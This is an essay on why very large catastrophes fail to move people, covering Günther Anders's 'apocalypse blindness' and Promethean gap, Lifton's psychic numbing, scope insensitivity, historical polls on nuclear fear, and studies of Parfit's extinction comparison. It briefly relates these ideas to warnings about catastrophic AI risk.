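# Apocalypse Blindness, Psychic Numbing and Scope Insensitivity: Why Very Large Catastrophes Fail to Move People, and What This Means for Warnings about AI

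## Background: the bomb, Günther Anders and the later psychologists

Many people accept that a nuclear war could kill most of humanity, yet live much as they would if it could not. Apocalypse blindness, psychic numbing and scope insensitivity are possible explanations. The German philosopher Günther Anders introduced the term "apocalypse blindness" in 1956 for people's inability to grasp and fear the man-made end of humanity even when they know the facts. Psychologists use "psychic numbing" to mean reduced feeling in response to mass death. Scope insensitivity, which first became a problem for economists, means that stated values or choices change little when the quantity at stake changes a great deal.

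The biochemist and Nobel laureate Albert Szent-Györgyi said he would risk his life for one man he saw suffering, yet could talk impersonally about a hundred million dead in ruined cities. "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million," he wrote. *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (Slovic and Lin, 2020), a chapter on how leaders might come to use nuclear weapons, opens with that remark. It also includes an example from the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg. Between 1955 and 1961 the US Strategic Air Command replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs, and the expected death toll of the American war plan rose from about fifteen million to more than two hundred million. On Ellsberg's account, the planners aimed the more powerful bombs at essentially the same, slowly growing, set of targets, without anyone having newly judged that a war would require so many more deaths.

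Ignorance does not explain that case, since the estimates existed. But by itself, carrying on as before is weak evidence of blindness or numbness. Some people carry on because they think the danger is remote. Others are very afraid but lack efficacy, the belief that an available action would work and that they can carry it out. To an observer, both look like someone who knows about the danger and feels nothing. A more frightening warning might move the person who feels nothing but not help the one who is already afraid.

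### Günther Anders and his writings on the bomb

Anders (1902–1992) grew up in Germany as Günther Stern. His father was the psychologist William Stern, whom people remember mainly for his work on the intelligence quotient, and Jason Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, notes that Anders dedicated his main book to him. The son studied philosophy under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger. Harold Marcuse, in *Günther Anders (Guenther Anders; Gunther Anders) on the Web*, explains the change of name: a Berlin editor who had too many writers called Stern suggested that he name himself something different, and he took the German word for "different", *anders*. (Marcuse is a historian, and Anders lodged for a time with his grandparents.)

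Anders, who was Jewish, fled to Paris in 1933 and moved to the United States in 1936. He did menial work there, including in a Hollywood warehouse of historical costumes, and later lectured at the New School for Social Research in New York. His marriage to the philosopher Hannah Arendt ended in 1937. He returned to Europe in 1950, settled in Vienna, and in 1954 founded an anti-nuclear movement with the writer Robert Jungk. From 1959 he exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had flown a support plane on the Hiroshima mission.

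In a 1982 introduction quoted on the website Aphelis, Anders recalled that the radio news of the Hiroshima bombing on 6 August 1945 left him in a stupor that he could not talk or write his way out of for years. Only in 1952 or 1953 did he manage to write something, and by his own account it was hardly more than a confession that he, and people generally, could not picture what they had produced. A few days later it struck him that this inability was itself the danger, because it made another Hiroshima likely. His theory therefore began with his own failure of imagination, which he assumed everyone shared, though he had no survey or experiment to support that assumption.

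Three texts contain most of what Anders said on the subject. The longest is "On the Bomb and the Roots of Our Apocalypse Blindness", one of four essays in *The Obsolescence of the Human* (*Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*), published in German in 1956. The other essays deal with people's shame before their own machines, radio and television, and Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*. The American magazine *Dissent* printed a short excerpt of the bomb essay in English in spring 1956, under the title "Reflections on the H Bomb". Progressive Geographies, in *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human*, dates the first full English translation of the book, by Christopher John Müller for the University of Minnesota Press, to December 2025. The translation covers only the 1956 volume. A second volume came out in German in 1980.

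The newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published "Commandments in the Atomic Age" on 13 or 14 July 1957 (accounts differ). Anders's wife, Charlotte Zelka, translated it into English in 1959 so that he could send it to Eatherly.

Anders wrote the third text, "Theses for the Atomic Age", for student protesters. A Students' Committee against Nuclear Armament invited him to Berlin in February 1959, as Anna Pollmann recounts in *The Second Death*. He gave a two-day seminar at the Free University on the moral problems of the atomic age, and at the end the students asked him for something to discuss. The editor of a Spanish edition, *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (2019), adds that Anders wanted the theses used only for debate, which probably explains why they are short numbered claims with little argument between them. The German text appeared in 1960 and Zelka's English version in the *Massachusetts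 Review* in spring 1962.

Anders's readership stayed modest. By the time he collected his atomic writings in a book in 1972, the first anti-nuclear movement had already faded and public attention had moved to the Vietnam War, according to *Endzeitstimmungsbild* (Dries and Walker, 2023). The book did better in 1981, under a new title and with a new round of missile deployments expected, but it has sold a little over 17,000 copies to date.

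### Lifton, Slovic and the economists

Robert Jay Lifton (1926–2025) was an American psychiatrist. In April 1962, while in Japan to study the country's youth, he went to Hiroshima and met a psychologist at the university there. According to *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"*, a history of Cold War psychology and the two bombings, he was astonished that nobody had attempted a comprehensive psychological study of what had happened seventeen years earlier. His work with the survivors made his name, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *Robert Jay Lifton*, lists it beside his research on the doctors who took part in Nazi crimes. He opposed nuclear weapons until his death, which the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, whose advisory council he had sat on, marked with a tribute. In an interview with Michigan Public (2023), he explained that people who go through very great trauma either close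 down or open out. He called the closing down psychic numbing, "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". Lifton therefore started from people who had lived through an atomic attack, whereas Anders was writing about people who had only heard of one.

Paul Slovic, an American psychologist at the University of Oregon and the research institute Decision Research, studies how people judge risks. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), he asked why decent people, who will go to great lengths to rescue one person in distress, have repeatedly ignored genocide. He was writing during the killings in Darfur, in western Sudan. In all of 2004, the American network ABC had given Darfur eighteen minutes on its nightly news, NBC five and CBS three. Slovic looked for an answer in the way feelings ordinarily fail to keep up with numbers, but he acknowledged that this explanation was incomplete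 and needed further testing. The paper won him the Otto Klineberg Award from a society of social psychologists, according to his curriculum vitae (2025).

Economists came to the subject by accident, while trying to put a monetary value on things that aren't bought and sold. Governments need such values when deciding whether to dam a valley, and courts need them when setting damages for an oil spill. Environmental economists therefore asked people in surveys how much they would pay to protect a lake or a population of birds. In some surveys, the amounts hardly rose when the number of lakes or birds rose many times over. This was a problem for a method meant to measure value, and economists argued over whether the fault lay in the questions or in the people answering them. Philosophers and writers on charity have since taken up the finding, often calling it "scope neglect". A Prindle Institute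 essay (2022) applies it to nuclear war and to charities' television appeals, which tend to show one or two individuals and leave out the totals.

Slovic has recently returned to the bomb, in his chapter with Lin and in a 2026 essay. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* summarises the essay as a case for reducing the risk now and eventually abolishing the weapons. Other researchers have run experiments. For example, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tested whether psychic numbing and related effects influence support for nuclear strikes among nearly 3,000 Americans.

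There is little evidence that these writers read one another. The title of Slovic's 2007 paper includes "psychic numbing", the phrase Lifton had used for the Hiroshima survivors, although the two men mean different things by it. At least one German psychoanalytic article cites both Anders and Lifton, but there seems to be no record of Lifton, Slovic or the economists drawing on Anders. Lifton could have read Anders's "Theses", which came out in English in the same season that Lifton first went to Hiroshima, but the timing doesn't show that they influenced him.

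Astrid Grelz's *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?* (2026), a study of Anders and two fellow philosophers, gives an example of better evidence of influence. It cites letters showing that Hans Jonas, before he published a book of essays in 1974, apologised to Anders for coming so close to his arguments. Karl Jaspers's ideas on the bomb also resemble those of Anders, but Grelz finds no sign that Jaspers ever read the 1956 book. She argues that the foundations of his nuclear ethics were already in his own *Man in the Modern Age*, published well before the atomic bomb existed. Without evidence like Jonas's letters, the likeness between Anders and the American researchers counts for now as a coincidence. It may be an informative one, because if they did work independently, their agreement is stronger evidence for the idea than if one had learned it from another.

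Anders did take one thing from psychology, a piece of vocabulary about thresholds.

### Some terms from psychology and economics

A sensory threshold is the weakest stimulus a person can notice. Someone in a silent room will not hear a watch ticking at the far end, but will begin to hear it at some point while walking closer. That point shifts a little from one trial to the next, so experimenters usually define the threshold as the strength that people detect half the time. A stimulus below it is called subliminal, from the Latin *limen*, meaning threshold. Psychologists had long known that a stimulus can be too weak to produce a reaction, and Anders suggested that it can also be too large.

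Affect is a quick feeling that something is good or bad. Slovic illustrates it with how fast a feeling arises at the word "treasure" or "hate". The feeling doesn't come from reasoning and need not be conscious. A shopper who puts back a carton of milk because it smells slightly off has acted on affect before thinking about bacteria. Slovic's argument rests on the strong claim that information which arouses no affect has no meaning for people and so plays no part in their decisions. If so, a reader could understand a death toll well enough to repeat it an hour later and still not be moved by it.

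Willingness to pay is the most that a person would give up to get something. Somebody who would buy an umbrella in a downpour for up to twenty dollars has a willingness to pay of twenty dollars. Researchers can watch what people pay for umbrellas, but for the survival of a bird species they usually have to ask, and people do not have to pay the sum they name. People may then name a sum that expresses approval of the cause, much as they would put a coin in a collecting tin without asking how many children the charity feeds. Such answers would barely change with the number of birds, even from somebody who cared about every one of them, so they do not prove that people's concern stays the same as the number grows.

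Most of the evidence on these ideas comes from experiments, and a single experiment can mislead. Replicating a study means running it again, normally with new participants, to see whether the result recurs. If it doesn't, the original study may have been flawed, its result may have been due to chance, or the conditions may have differed the second time.

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate the average size of an effect and how much it varies between settings. Larger and more precise studies get more weight. Researchers who find no effect are less likely to publish, so an average over published studies tends to be too high unless the analyst corrects for the missing ones.

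### Why people now ask the question about AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Permanent loss of control means that people can no longer correct or switch off the systems that run their affairs, and can never regain the ability to do so. People disagree about how likely these outcomes are.

Readers of Anders saw a parallel with the bomb because many of the warnings about AI come from the people building it. In Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World*, Robert Bellafiore points to employees of the leading AI companies who say that their machines threaten humanity's existence, yet keep building them. He writes that most observers find this jarring to the point of absurdity, but that Anders would not have been surprised, because he held that people's power to make things had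 outgrown their power to imagine what those things would do. Bellafiore may be right about some of these employees. But a person can also imagine the outcome clearly and still build a dangerous technology, in the belief, which may be mistaken, that others will build it anyway and take less care.

The dangers of the bomb and of AI also differ in ways that affect how people respond to them. After August 1945, people could look at photographs of Hiroshima, and Lifton could interview survivors. AI has not caused a catastrophe on that scale, so people who hear the warning have to decide whom to believe without such evidence. They may also use AI for everyday tasks such as writing letters, which was never true of the bomb. Some of what looks like numbness about AI could therefore be doubt about the warning. Experiments on mass death cannot separate the two, because participants generally take the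 deaths as given.

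## Apocalypse blindness: Anders's argument step by step

In his 1956 essay on the bomb, Anders tried to explain why people were not afraid of it. Albert Einstein had warned, in a message to Italian atomic scientists, that the road was leading ever more clearly to general annihilation. People read this in their newspapers and carried on. Anders wrote that he could find no sign of fear, not even as much as the threat of a flu epidemic would have caused.

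Writers of the time often spoke of an "age of anxiety". Anders thought the name fit the years of dictatorship, camps and burning cities, but not the decade after them. By then, he complained, anxiety had become a commodity, found in expensive literary journals and advertisements for sleeping pills, and everyone talked about it though very few people felt it. He proposed "age of inability to fear" instead. He also thought the bomb had come at a bad time for people to fear it, just when millions were going to bed for the first time in years without expecting the police or an air raid.

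Anders thought people were unafraid because they lacked imagination, not because they were brave. He opened the essay with a saying from Molussia, a country he had invented: "Courage? Lack of imagination!" But he also told his readers that he was exaggerating on purpose. He argued that people played the bomb down so consistently that a writer had to overstate it to the same degree. So he may not have meant it literally when he said he could find no fear at all.

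### The Promethean gap

Anders's main explanation for apocalypse blindness was the Promethean gap (*prometheisches Gefälle*), the distance between what humans can make or do and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. *Gefälle* means a slope or drop, and writers in English, including Dawsey, also call it the "Promethean gradient". Earlier writers had admired Prometheus, the Titan who gave humans fire in Greek myth, as a rebel, but Anders used him to represent a creature whose powers have outgrown its other faculties.

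Anders did not number the steps of his argument. Set out in order, they are roughly these:

1. People have several faculties, including making, thinking, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility. Each can deal only with things up to a certain size.
2. Some faculties stretch more than others. Making and thinking can expand at will, imagination much less, and feeling hardly at all.
3. As making grows, the distance between the faculties grows too, until they no longer deal with the same object.
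4. With the bomb, people have passed that point. They can build it, use it and know what it would do, but cannot adequately imagine the result, fear it or feel responsible for it.
5. These limits are part of being human, so neither rank nor expertise frees anyone from them.

It follows that people can know about nuclear destruction without grasping it, and that this includes the people who could order it.

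Anders illustrated the differences between the faculties with a scale. People can murder thousands, perhaps imagine ten dead, and mourn or repent one at most. He said the same of fear. A person can fear their own death, but sharing the mortal fear of ten others is already too much. At the thought of the apocalypse, he wrote, the soul goes on strike and the thought "remains a word."

Anders did not consider the gap itself a defect. The faculties have different jobs, and it would probably be a biological disadvantage if they all had the same reach. Someone who felt every death he could think about could not get through a newspaper. The gap becomes dangerous when it grows so large that one faculty no longer influences another. Anders's example was an airman who told an interviewer after a bombing mission that, during the flight, he had not been able to stop thinking about the $175 he still owed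 on his refrigerator.

The gap takes several forms. Dawsey lists those between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and the machine and the human body, and *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* adds one between production and needs. In the bomb essay, Anders emphasized the gap between knowing and grasping. He wrote that people undeniably knew what an atomic war would bring, but that they *only* knew it, and that such knowledge was closer to ignorance than to understanding. He suspected that people called out "I know, I know!" to avoid having to know any more.

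Anders thought that presidents and commanders-in-chief grasped the catastrophe as little as miners and infantrymen did. Some people knew far more about the bomb than others, but he argued that nobody was competent to control it, so the power to end the world would always be held by people unfit to have it.

### How well the steps hold

The claim about making is the easiest to accept, and the growth in the American war plan's expected death toll supports it. But Anders recognised that once a stockpile is big enough to kill everyone, more bombs do not widen the gap. He illustrated this with a story in the manner of Jonathan Swift. An official must increase the power of the hydrogen bomb every day. He loses his mind when he realises that he can keep improving the weapon forever, but the effect will always be the same end of the world.

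Most of the argument rests on the claim that people's capacity to feel barely expands, and Anders had no measurements to support it. In one passage he says people can kill thousands, and in another tens of thousands. He used these figures to illustrate an order of difficulty, in which killing is easy and remorse is hard, and taken literally they are wrong. A woman who loses three friends in a car crash can mourn all three. Anders could reply that she mourns them one by one and cannot feel a grief three times as large, let alone a thousand times. This claim is more plausible, and psychologists can test it.

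Anders was less sure of the claim than the scale suggests. When he recommended exercises for enlarging the imagination, he admitted that he did not know whether the capacity to feel was rigid, and wrote that if it was, the situation was hopeless.

The airman is weak evidence that the faculties have lost contact. Anders named neither the man nor the interviewer, and he allowed that the answer might have been cynical. The airman may also have thought about his refrigerator to avoid thinking about the city, in which case his feelings were still in touch with what he was doing and he was keeping them at a distance. A few pages later Anders gave a more serious example, the extermination camp employee who was also a good father. Such men existed, but they could see their victims every day, so a failure to imagine something too large and remote does not explain how they went home and played with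 their children.

Anders anticipated the objection that he was only restating the familiar difference between abstract thought, which has a wide range, and perception, which takes in only what is in front of it. On this view, it is unsurprising that people can reckon with a hundred thousand deaths but picture only a few. He answered that the difference between what people can do and what they can imagine is related to this one but not identical, because destroying a city is an action rather than abstract thought, and imagining the destroyed city is not perception.

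I think this reply succeeds for the gap between making and imagining, but it works less well for the gap between knowing and grasping. The knowledge that a war would kill two hundred million people *is* abstract, and most of what it lacks is the kind of detail that perception would supply. The old distinction might explain most of that case without any theory of a Promethean gap.

Still, some evidence suggests that people can know a fact about the bomb without taking it in. Eberhart (1947) reported on surveys of Americans in June and August 1946, before and after the US Navy tested atomic bombs at Bikini. Ninety-eight per cent had heard of the bomb. Most of those who estimated how long other countries would need to build one thought it would not be very long. Yet many of the same people said the bomb had made peace easier to keep, because other countries would not dare to provoke the United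 States. They were reasoning as if the American monopoly would last, although they had just said it wouldn't. Eberhart concluded that people could accept such judgements "without incorporating them into their attitudes and ways of thinking".

That is close to what Anders meant by knowing without grasping, and it does not depend on how much anyone felt. But people also fail to connect their beliefs about many subjects smaller than an apocalypse, such as their pensions.

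The argument is also ambiguous about whether people are unable to feel enough fear or are avoiding it. Anders mostly described an inability, with feelings too small for their object. But the people who call out "I know, I know!" are avoiding the subject. Early in the essay he also wrote that people were afraid of fear, both their own and other people's, and someone who avoids fear must be capable of it.

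### Scientists, presidents and workers

Anders himself mentioned an exception to his claim that nobody is exempt. He saw no panic anywhere "apart from" the agitation among scientists, and he remarked that fear of the apocalypse had for the first time taken hold of people who were not religious. In a note he described another new figure, the worker who is troubled by his part in making a product, and referred to the case of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. If some of the people who knew most about the bomb were also the most frightened of it, detailed, first-hand knowledge may help people to grasp it.

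Dawsey, who was writing for socialists, instead asked what happens to the conflict between workers and capitalists if the failure to comprehend comes from human nature. Anders had dismissed the question. He thought it "outright absurd" to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one, and he treated Marx's idea that culture lags behind the economy as only one example of a much wider gap. Dawsey suspects that this makes technology seem to develop on its own, which leaves out competition and the pursuit of profit and makes it hard to say who could resist.

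Anders has a good reply in the case of the bomb, since the Soviet Union had abolished its capitalists and still built hydrogen bombs. But Dawsey's objection also applies to power in general, where it is harder to answer. A president and a miner may be equally unable to picture a burning city, but only the president can order it burned. Calling them equally blind doesn't explain why one person has that power or how the others might take it away.

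Anders did take some account of power. He accused the people who run industrial production of trying to silence warnings about the bomb because, he thought, they feared that a successful protest against one product would set a precedent for protests against others. In the part of the essay about history, he also gave an explanation of the blindness in which power mattered more than human nature.

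### The historical roots

Anders called the gap the main root of apocalypse blindness, but he did not think people had always been so unafraid. In earlier centuries, minor events or mere omens had set off great waves of terror and hope about the end of the world. By the 1950s, when the end had become a real possibility, people were calm.

Anders blamed apocalypse blindness on the belief in progress. Someone who believes that history improves automatically expects the improvement to go on forever. To such a person, bad things just haven't got better yet and will soon be in the past. He cannot conceive of anything truly bad, or of an end, so he cannot conceive of a bad end. He also sees no need to look far ahead, since the future will arrive by itself. Anders wrote that for a reader in 1956, 1967 counted as the future, but nobody could think of the people of 2500 as their descendants. Even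 people who had stopped believing in progress kept the expectations that went with it.

Eberhart found attitudes much like this in 1946. Only a quarter of Americans said there was no defence against the bomb. Well over a third expected the United States to develop a defence before any other country could build the weapon, and this belief was common even among the relatively well informed. They argued that scientists who had invented the bomb could also invent a protection against it.

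However, this explanation is hard to square with the Promethean gap. Anders wrote that the fear of hell was greater than any fear his contemporaries could muster, and far closer to the fear they now needed. If people once felt fear on that scale, human feeling cannot be too small for the apocalypse by nature, and must have shrunk or fallen out of practice. Both claims could hold if believers feared hell mainly for themselves, since nuclear war requires people to fear for everyone. But then the difficulty is caring about others on a large scale, and Anders could no longer say simply that his contemporaries were unable to fear.

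Anders next traced apocalypse blindness to the suppression of death. He argued that people who believe in endless improvement find death embarrassing, so they hide it. He pointed to American undertakers who made corpses up to look alive, and to cemeteries that advertised along highways and in the subway like holiday resorts, as if the dead had merely had a "change of residence". His second example was Darwinism, in which the death of whole species serves the rise of stronger life. He conceded that he had picked these examples quite arbitrarily, and they prove little. A family may want a dead father to look asleep precisely because death frightens them.

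Anders gave more space to the way people work. He argued that employees in a large modern firm go along with an operation whose purpose others have set, which is neither really acting nor being passive. He called such people "medial". They carry out their own step conscientiously and so have no need of a conscience, because everyone treats work as respectable, even when it produces poison gas. In Gabriele Althaus's reading of Anders, which appears in Political Theology Network's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, this blurs the distinction between labour and action.

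Anders had in mind the defendants in trials for crimes against humanity. Many of them seemed hurt that anyone should hold them personally responsible for something they had only taken part in. Anders had escaped being murdered by such men through pure chance, as he put it, and he had no wish to excuse them. He called the workplace "the birthplace of the conformist" and argued that the defendants had behaved in the camps much as their workplaces had trained them to.

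From there Anders explained apocalypse blindness in several ways. The medial worker never reaches a goal of his own, because his work stops when the siren sounds and starts again the next day. He therefore loses any real sense of a future, and with it the thought that the future could end. He is also used to regarding every product as morally neutral, so the idea of an absolutely immoral product seems silly to him.

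This may describe someone who machines parts for a warhead, but it is less convincing about the rest of the population. Eberhart quoted a man who picked apples for a dollar a bushel and asked, "So why should I worry about the bomb?" He does not fit the description at all, since he could presumably see what his work was for.

Anders took a German proverb, roughly "What I don't know can't upset me," and changed it to "What I cannot do does not concern me." He argued that people soon stop taking in matters in which they have no say. He listed the division of labour, property, pressure to conform and political force among the things that deny them a say. He thought this was how thousands of people under the Nazis could know about the extermination camps and live as if they didn't, because they had never been in a position to consider doing anything about them.

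Most unworried Americans in 1946 gave reasons of this kind. Half of those in Eberhart's surveys said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter said they were worried. But only one in seven of the unworried said this was because the bomb was no threat. Most admitted the danger and said there was no use worrying about something you can't help, or that it was a matter for the government or the scientists. One knew that the bomb could destroy whole cities, but said, "I let the government worry about it." *One Nation Underground*, a history of the fallout shelter, adds that two-thirds of the people in a 1946 survey expected another war.

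They may have been giving a respectable excuse for an indifference they would have felt anyway. But if they meant it, the size of the catastrophe had little to do with their calm. They might have worried more if they had believed they could do something, however many lives were at stake. This also goes some way towards answering Dawsey, since on this account people are blind partly because others hold the power.

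### Were people in the 1950s really unafraid?

The 1946 surveys were done before the hydrogen bomb existed, when only the United States had atomic weapons. For the years just before Anders published, the evidence is mixed. According to Gallup's *Atomic Anxiety 1951*, half of Americans said in 1951 that they would feel unsafe in their own community in an atomic war, while 42 per cent said they would feel safe. Some of those who felt safe had good reason to, since an enemy was more likely to bomb Chicago than a farm in Nebraska. The share who would feel unsafe was 56 per cent in larger cities and 44 per cent in rural areas.

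The sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed a poll of 6,500 Americans in the summer of 1954. Only 8 per cent were "worried most" about war and other world problems, while the great majority worried about personal matters, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Not Many Worry About War*. This looks like the airman's preoccupation with his refrigerator on a national scale, though the poll shows only what people worried about most. Someone who worried most about rent could also have been afraid of war.

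By contrast, Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes profound nuclear fear in America for more than a decade before 1963. Much of this fear came from fallout. American tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen. (Anders printed a memorial poem for one of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, in the notes to his book.) Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90, a dangerous product of the tests, began to show up in wheat and milk. That year, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem.

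Anders had a reply to this sort of evidence. He wrote that organised protests confirmed that the danger was acute, but did not prove that millions of people were expecting the end in fear. The same could apply to a poll, since people can name nuclear war as the top problem without feeling afraid. But some of the evidence concerns what people did. When President Kennedy urged Americans to prepare for an attack in 1961, a flood of panicky requests for advice followed, and the government distributed thirty-five million copies of a civil defence booklet. When Gallup asked at about the same time whether fears of nuclear war or fallout had affected people's outlook on life or their plans, thirty per cent spoke of a general dread or fear.

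So Anders was wrong if he meant that nobody was afraid, or that nobody could be. He is easier to defend as an observer of his own moment, because most of the fear that Boyer documents came after the essay, although it had begun to build by then. The number of American magazine articles about nuclear weapons had already surged in 1954, and Boyer's examples of the period's nuclear literature include *Reflections on the H Bomb*, the excerpt from Anders's essay that Dissent published. Anders also claimed that a search for real fear would turn up very little in Vienna, Paris, London or New York. These polls are all American, so of those cities they bear only on New York.

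Anders may have meant only that people felt much too little fear, since he called them "illiterates of fear" compared with the fear the situation called for. No poll can refute this, because nobody knows what percentage of people should have been frightened, or how frightened they should have been.

The later decline in public fear is harder for Anders to explain. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. By 1965 the share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem had fallen from 64 to 16 per cent, and war soon vanished from the list, although Boyer notes that both countries kept building and deploying weapons rapidly. A fixed limit on human feeling cannot by itself explain fear that rises and falls. People seem to have responded to dangers that were close and of an ordinary size, such as poison in the milk or a crisis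 over Berlin, and to have relaxed when a treaty dealt with the nearest of them. Anders could accept that much, since it means their fear did not keep pace with the weapons.

But some of the fear remained. On the evening of 9 November 1965, a power failure blacked out the north-eastern United States, and many people assumed that a nuclear war had started.

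## "Supraliminal" events, and whether extinction is only a larger number

Anders used the word "supraliminal" in two senses that readers easily confuse. In 1956 he applied it to events too large to belong to history, and from 1959 he used it for stimuli too large for a person to react to. Neither sense settles whether human extinction is only a very large number of deaths. If it is, research on how people respond to growing death tolls covers it, but if extinction is a different kind of loss, people could respond perfectly to the number of deaths and still fail to recognize that loss.

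### Events too large for history

In section 10 of *Über die Bombe und die Wurzeln unserer Apokalypse-Blindheit*, his 1956 essay on the bomb, Anders explained "historically supraliminal" events by contrasting them with an afternoon nap he had taken on the same day three years earlier. The nap was part of the historical situation, but it was historically subliminal because no politician would have planned around it and no historian would record it. A supraliminal event is too large to be an episode in history. If Atlantis really sank, he wrote, its sinking was the end of history rather than a catastrophe within it.

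He thought the same of atomic war. The preparations would still belong to history, because the people making them would hope to achieve something, but history would end with the first explosions. Some people might survive, but only as "contaminated nature in contaminated nature", no longer as historical beings. So an event can be historically supraliminal without killing everyone.

Atlantis is an awkward example because, in Plato's telling, Egyptian priests kept a record of it and passed the story to a visitor from Athens, so history had carried on elsewhere. Anders also stretched the term when he applied it to atomic tests. He argued that nobody could seal a test off from the world, so the laboratory became as large as the globe. As evidence he cited thyroid glands with a hundred times the normal radioactivity, up to 1,500 miles from the testing grounds. That is a good reason to call a test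 a real event rather than an experiment. But it makes the tests part of history, and historians have written about them ever since.

This definition does not depend on what anyone feels, so the essay on Anders at Political Theology Network discusses the phrase as part of his thinking about time.

### Stimuli too large to react to

In thesis 11 of the "Theses for the Atomic Age", Anders argued that the larger the possible effect of an action, the less the person acting can picture it, regret it or feel responsible for it, and the weaker their inhibition against acting. People can perhaps still imagine or repent the murder of one human being, he wrote, but not the elimination of a hundred thousand. He called such an effect a supraliminal stimulus, too large to cause a reaction or trigger any inhibition, and he thought psychologists had overlooked it.

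In thesis 11, Anders claims that feeling and restraint weaken as the deed gets larger. This goes further than the Promethean gap, which would widen even if feeling stayed constant while weapons became more powerful. He had already made the stronger claim in the 1956 essay, without the word "supraliminal", when he wrote that inhibitions, fears and remorse develop in inverse proportion to the size of the deed. Taken literally, this means that killing a hundred thousand people would meet a hundred-thousandth of the resistance that killing one person does. He can't have meant that figure seriously, but he did mean that resistance falls as the deed grows.

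His example doesn't show that the larger number makes killing easier, though. He observed that eliminating a hundred thousand people by pressing a button is incomparably easier than killing one individual, but the two acts also seem to differ in method. Pressing a button to kill one distant stranger might be just as easy, in which case distance would explain the ease. To isolate the effect of number, a researcher has to keep the method the same and vary the number of deaths, which experimenters did only much later.

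It is also unclear whether Anders meant that people have no reaction or that they recoil. Robert Bellafiore, in Compact, takes him to mean that people retreat from evils of this size, which is itself a reaction, instead of gasping in awe as Kurtz does in Joseph Conrad's novel.

Hiroshima was supraliminal only in the 1959 sense. By Anders's account, its death toll was too large for anyone to feel, yet histories of the century record it, and he dated a new age from it. Conversely, if everybody became infertile, the last people might die in old age, most of them mourned by friends, and history could end without any single death toll too large to feel.

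### The loss of the frame

In thesis 8, Anders gave a reason for thinking that extinction is more than a very large death toll. He wrote that it is hard enough to imagine that someone you love no longer exists. But that person is missing from a world that continues, and the mourner can take that world for granted. Extinction would remove the world itself, or at least the human world. Anders thought that people lacked the natural capacity to imagine this, but that they had to try because they were able to cause it.

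He also counted the dead among those who would lose by human extinction. In thesis 7 he described past, present and future generations as members of one association, with grandchildren as "neighbours in time". If humanity ended, he argued, its ancestors would die a second time, because it would be as if they had never lived.

Theses 8 and 11 explain the difficulty differently. If imagination has already failed at a hundred thousand deaths, extinction adds no new obstacle. If the obstacle is the missing frame, it would remain even in the infertile world, where nobody dies early. Both explanations could be true, but they differ on what would help. Fewer deaths should make a catastrophe easier to grasp if the problem is the number, but not if it is the missing frame.

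One objection is that people, especially novelists and film-makers, often picture a world without humans. Anders could fairly reply that these pictures always include a spectator, if only the reader or the camera, and so they keep the frame. But this reply makes his claim almost impossible to test, since anyone who reports a picture has been its spectator. Researchers can more easily test whether people judge extinction to be worse than the number of deaths alone would make it.

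*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which extinction differs from ordinary death because having children can't make up for it, whereas children partly make up for the risk of individual death by living on after their parents. In the model, the risk of extinction therefore always makes people more impatient to consume now, and acknowledging it reduces their incentive to prevent it. The model doesn't show that real people reason this way, but it does describe people who do little about the danger without being apocalypse-blind.

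### Parfit's three outcomes

The British philosopher Derek Parfit put the question in a form that survey researchers could use. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before it, but Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. He thought the greater difference was between 99 and 100 per cent (see the reference article *Derek Parfit*).

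In a population of eight billion, a war that kills 99 per cent causes about 7.9 billion deaths, and killing the survivors adds only another 80 million. Anyone who counts only deaths must therefore disagree with Parfit. *Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, 2018) separates Parfit's prediction about other people from his ethical view. He thought other people would focus on the individuals who suffer and die, while his own view rested on the future that extinction would destroy.

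Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested the prediction on about 2,300 people in Britain and the United States. They did not specify a nuclear war, and they replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations. They lowered the toll of the middle outcome from 99 to 80 per cent to make humanity's recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and the death of everyone as worst then judged which difference in badness was greater.

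The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions. One version concerned zebras instead of people. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile but did not kill them. A third added a short reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from the loss of 80 per cent and go on to a long future. In the "utopia" version, humanity would eventually live for a very long time without war, crime or depression if it survived. The table gives the share who thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was greater. The last column is for a separate sample of 71 people who thought the most important cause was reducing existential risk, which includes the risk of extinction.

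| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| People die, with a utopian future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

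So Parfit was right about most people. But the percentages exclude the 17 per cent of British participants in the plain version, and about a third of the students, who ranked the outcomes differently. Some of them may have thought it better for nobody to survive than for a fifth of humanity to survive in the ruins, and the question about differences did not capture that view of extinction.

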